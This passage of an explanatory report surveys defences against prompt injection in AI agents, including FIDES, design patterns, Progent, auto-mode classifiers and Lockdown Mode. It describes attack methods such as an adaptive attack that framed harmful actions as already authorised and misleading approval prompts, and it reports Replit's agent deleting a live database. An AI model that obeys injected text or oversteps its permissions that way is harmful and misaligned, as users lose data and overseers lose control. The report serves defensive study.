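| Setting | No defence | Rules only | FIDES with rules |
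|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. Part of that loss comes from tasks where the right next step depends on what the agent reads, which make up about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks. For example, FIDES deliberately stops the agent from paying a bill according to instructions in a file, because an attacker could have written the file. The rest comes from GPT-4o's difficulty working with text it can't see. OpenAI's o1 raised completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less.

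The comparison also leaves out that, without such a defence, many products ask the user before every consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the tasks an agent can finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action finished 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks alone, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, the paper's extension of FIDES, finished 59.1%, because it tells the model the rules so that the model can take them into account when planning.

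Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If the email lists ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of ten, but that decision also covers any text in the email that the user can't see. Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests only in runs without an attack, and assumed that a person would reject harmful requests during an attack.

The perfect security score for FIDES also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if AgentDojo ever places an injection there, but someone building an agent for a real mailbox has no list of where injections will appear. FIDES tracks only direct movements of data. If an agent opens one website when a contract has been signed and another when it hasn't, whoever runs the sites can learn whether it was signed, even though the agent sent them nothing secret.

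### Six patterns and their costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably secure with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six patterns for doing so, including Willison's and the one behind CaMeL. In each pattern, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

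| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the builder didn't foresee | Almost nothing through outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Changing course because of what it finds | Alter the details of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
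| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that can't be split up by document | Get their own document wrongly included |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and the main model handles only labels | Simplicity, and decisions that depend on the full text | Falsify the text the quarantined model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Tasks it can't plan in advance | Falsify the data the program works on |
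| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Answers that reflect the details of the request | Inject through the data the system retrieves |

Context minimisation is the only pattern aimed mainly at attacks by the user. It might have helped the Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a car for a dollar. The model would first turn the customer's message into a database search for current offers. The software would then delete the message, including the demand for a binding one-dollar deal, before the model wrote its reply.

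Map-reduce suits jobs such as finding this month's invoices among hundreds of files and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to trick the model into passing it on to the accounts department, but could achieve as much by sending a fake invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the system treats the other files.

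Planning in advance gives only partial protection. Suppose an assistant tidying a user's files commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a shared drive, because the plan doesn't restrict which files it moves or where it puts them. For the same reason, a plan that includes replying to the salesman protects Maya only if something also controls what goes into the reply.

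### Attackers who know the design

The inventors of these systems have mostly tested them against fixed lists of attacks. Filters and training also looked excellent in such tests, until Nasr and colleagues attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported a small test like Nasr's on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do.

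Narisetty and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and repeated everything three times. Standard attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding in 2.6%. It targeted Progent's only language-model component, which writes the rules and can relax them while the agent works. The attack described the harmful action as routine and already authorised so that this component would permit it. The researchers suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions.

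The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and required about 15 times as many calls to the model. The experiment did not include attacks on CaMeL or FIDES.

There is still good reason to expect such systems to hold up better than filters, because an attacker can't get past a fixed rule just by finding more persuasive wording and has to reach the goal through actions the rule allows. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing that kind of attack next. The refund tests described earlier partly did so, and Progent stopped few of the attacks in them.

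### In shipped products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announces the release of FIDES to developers as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The toolkit carries the labels for trust and secrecy from one tool call to the next, but each developer still has to label the sources and set the rules. Narisetty and colleagues note that this version treats unlabeled data as trusted. If a developer forgot to label the inbox, the system would trust the salesman's email as much as Maya's own files.

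Some products, such as ChatGPT in its Lockdown Mode, close ways out without changing how the model handles text.

In December 2025, Google introduced the User Alignment Critic for the agent in its Chrome browser, crediting the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspiration. The critic is a separate model that reviews the agent's proposed actions and can veto any that don't fit the user's goal. It receives only a description of the proposed action, not the web page. Google also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task.

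Chrome's agent gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL. Its main model still reads web pages while deciding what to do, so a page can influence its plan, and the critic that checks the plan is itself a language model. The critic is much harder to deceive because it does not see page text, and it should catch an agent that starts forwarding mail when the user asked for a train ticket. It may have more trouble with an inflated refund, which differs from a correct one only in the amount.

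## What do permissions, confirmations and administrator settings add?

Limiting what an assistant can access protects its user more reliably than asking the user for approval, because software enforces a permission every time, while people tend to approve whatever appears on the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which human reviewers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check stopped 89%. Vendors now offer settings that check actions automatically or turn off risky features. Some attacks still succeed, and vendors disagree about who is responsible for them.

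### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises Maya's mail needs to read it but not send or delete mail, so its connector should not offer commands for sending or deleting.

Ignoring this principle is called "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the nonprofit OWASP's list of the main risks in language-model applications, attributes the fault to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Maya's summariser has too much functionality if it comes with a send command it never needs, which the builder can fix by removing the command. It has too many permissions if its account can open every mailbox in the hotel, which the builder can fix by using an account that can read only Maya's mail. It has too much autonomy if it can send mail without a check by any person or program.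 Autonomy is harder to fix, because an assistant that is supposed to send replies needs the command, so a person or program has to judge each message.

OWASP's definition covers damage from any cause, including a model's own mistakes. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a development task, with no attacker involved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the incident to settings that let the agent write to live systems.

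Permissions also tend to grow, because each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access. Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow it again. By June 2026, almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

### Confirmation prompts

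Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve sensitive actions while the agent works. Such an approval request would protect Maya's quotes if she read it. But a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests, and people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them that it was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared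 after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment set up for the study, so people guarding their own files may do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Neither point easily explains why the testers got worse as a session went on. Independent measurements would help, but *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the DEF CON security conference, describes human approval as one of the least measured safeguards for agents.

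People may review more carefully when an agent asks less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some probably reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they see danger in it, but they have evidently read it. Human supervision also helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of 16 kinds of manipulative interface. People gave in out of habit, while agents often missed the trick or prioritized finishing the task, so a person and an agent may catch some of each other's mistakes.

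### Prompts that hide the action

Careful reading doesn't help if the approval prompt is misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* describes a technique that the security company Checkmarx published in December 2025. The attacker makes the approval prompt look harmless, and the user's approval then runs malicious code.

In July 2026, the security company Wiz described a related flaw, GhostApproval, in six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* explains that a stranger's project could contain an innocently named file that was really a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer. In several of the assistants, the approval prompt showed only the innocent name, so a developer who approved what looked like a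 change to a settings file could be giving the attacker a way to log in.

Wiz recommends that the software work out which file a change will really affect before it asks for approval, and warn the user if that file is outside the project. Before approving an email, Maya likewise needs to see the real address and the full message, not the assistant's description of them. Ordinary software can copy both from the tool call.

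### Auto mode

One way to avoid constant approval prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can act freely because it can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Auto mode instead sends each tool call to a classifier that checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Other actions go ahead without a prompt. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants Claude to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command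 by hand. A separate filter adds a warning to outside text that looks like an injection.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

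The classifier still makes mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial cases designed to find its weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it knows too little about the user's systems. Both are likely in Maya's job, where an email to an unfamiliar supplier can be routine. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

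Auto mode also contributed little to the result of the test described earlier, in which all 720 injection attempts failed. With auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. OpenAI's comparable feature made a larger difference, reducing the attack success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Wang and colleagues had argued that human judgement was indispensable, partly because none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. The spread of auto mode weakens that reason, but their others are stronger. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would and wouldn't accept, and even a perfect model can't recover information that nobody gave it. An attacker may also be able to deceive the checking model.

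### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off or limits ChatGPT features that could carry data out, rather than judging individual actions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. The table is based on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, as it stood in December 2026.

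| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | None from the web, and ordinary answers may not display any; uploads and image generation still work |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Data analysis | Only on files the user uploads |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the protections |
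| Connected apps, managed company accounts | Whatever the administrator allows |
| Memory, file uploads, sharing conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, the coding assistant | Unchanged |

Lockdown Mode would have stopped ShadowLeak, because that attack needed Deep Research to visit the attacker's web address. With the mode on, an injection can still distort an answer, and OpenAI warns that data may also escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

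Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could deceive, and inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI says that most people don't need Lockdown Mode and that it is intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams. Users of personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, but they are most likely to do so when a task needs the web, which is also when they are most exposed.

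### What administrators decide

In a managed company account, an administrator chooses which apps employees in Lockdown Mode can use, and can let an app read without letting it write. OpenAI advises against enabling any app the company doesn't trust, or any write action whose result an outsider might see. For example, if Maya's assistant could comment on a document that the linen company can also open, an injection could make it leak the quotes in a comment, without sending an email.

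The employer also has to keep its ordinary file permissions strict, because an assistant can find a payroll file that was shared too widely much faster than a colleague would. Some products let administrators choose whose content the assistant reads. Microsoft, for example, offers options to exclude outside email from some of Copilot's work.

Logs can show what an assistant read and did when its reply to the user hides it, but they don't prevent an attack. Lockdown Mode doesn't change what OpenAI logs, and eligible administrators have to review those records separately.

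Logs are useful only if they are complete. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot could give users information from a file without recording the access. A dishonest employee could have used this flaw to read sensitive files unnoticed. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found it by chance. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025, but Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* that Microsoft had no plans to tell customers. Without that notice, a company might not have known that its older logs could have gaps, and an investigator could have wrongly concluded from them that nobody had accessed a file.

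### Bug bounties and public identifiers

Microsoft told Korman that it would not give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier for software vulnerabilities, because it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". Other companies have also fixed flaws quietly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used indirect prompt injection to steal secret keys from three agents that work on GitHub. Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft-owned GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and updated its documentation, but none of the companies issued a CVE number or a public advisory.

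The omission matters most for tools that customers install themselves. Microsoft could repair EchoLeak on its own servers, but a team that keeps using an old version of a GitHub tool stays exposed until someone tells it to update. Security scanners won't flag the old version, because they look for CVE numbers. Vendors may hesitate to issue one because a CVE entry usually points customers to a safe version, and no version of these agents is completely safe from prompt injection, but an entry could still tell customers which version contains the latest protections. Some vendors do issue CVE numbers, as Cursor did for GhostApproval.

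*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Prompt injection was eligible under 10 of the 14 policies that took a position on it, and jailbreaking under three of 11.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason is fair when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but not when the user gets help attacking someone else. The second also applies to prompt injection, which most of these policies cover. Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks show that a company can pay for the most serious cases without paying for every one.

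Researchers also need to know that a vendor won't sue them. Piao and colleagues found some promise of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others.

In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models or face unspecified consequences. This requirement may not cover flaws that a researcher reports before anyone exploits them.

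### Models as insiders

On October 10, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay arguing that companies should treat advanced models as potential insider threats. He argues that models need not be malicious to pose a threat, because anyone capable who has access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised" (Financial Express, *'Insider risks'*). Nadella wants companies to assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, and warns companies not to rely on model makers' assurances (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*).

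NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) sets out seven principles from the essay. One is that a model must not be able to extend its own permissions. Another is that it must not control the evidence others use to assess it, so an agent's own account of its work can't replace a log.

The comparison suits prompt injection well, because an assistant that obeys the salesman's email is much like an honest employee deceived by a fraudster. The emergency brake could stop an agent partway through a thousand files, but it is less useful here because the quotes would be gone before anyone at the hotel noticed. Nadella also calls on companies to promptly inform those affected when an AI system fails. A year earlier, Microsoft had planned to do less than this about Copilot's incomplete logs.

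### Who carries the remaining risk

Nadella's advice leaves much of the work to the employer, which decides what a model can reach. OpenAI leaves more of the choice to users. It puts "Elevated Risk" labels on features such as network access in Codex because it thinks people should be able to decide whether to accept risks the industry hasn't yet solved. Google's Android Developers guidance, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, is for app builders, who should keep tools and permissions to a minimum and require human approval for every high-impact operation.

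Vendors disagreed in this way about GhostApproval. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had released no fix by the time Wiz published. Anthropic replied that a user who trusts a folder and approves a change to it is responsible for the decision. Although this argument would not oblige Anthropic to warn users, the company said in an update to Wiz's post, copied in ThreatCluster's *GhostApproval* (2026), that Claude Code had begun warning them about such links nine days before Wiz reported the flaw.

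Anthropic's argument is reasonable when a confirmation prompt shows what will happen. If the prompt names the wrong file, the user has not agreed to what actually happens. Anthropic's own experiment is also evidence against relying on approval, since the testers missed about six out of seven dangerous commands that were in plain view.

It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it controls. An employer can decide whether an assistant needs the whole mailbox, but it can't retrain the model or make a confirmation prompt show the true address. Maya controls even less. In auto mode she never sees most of the actions, so if the classifier lets a theft through, nobody can say she approved it.
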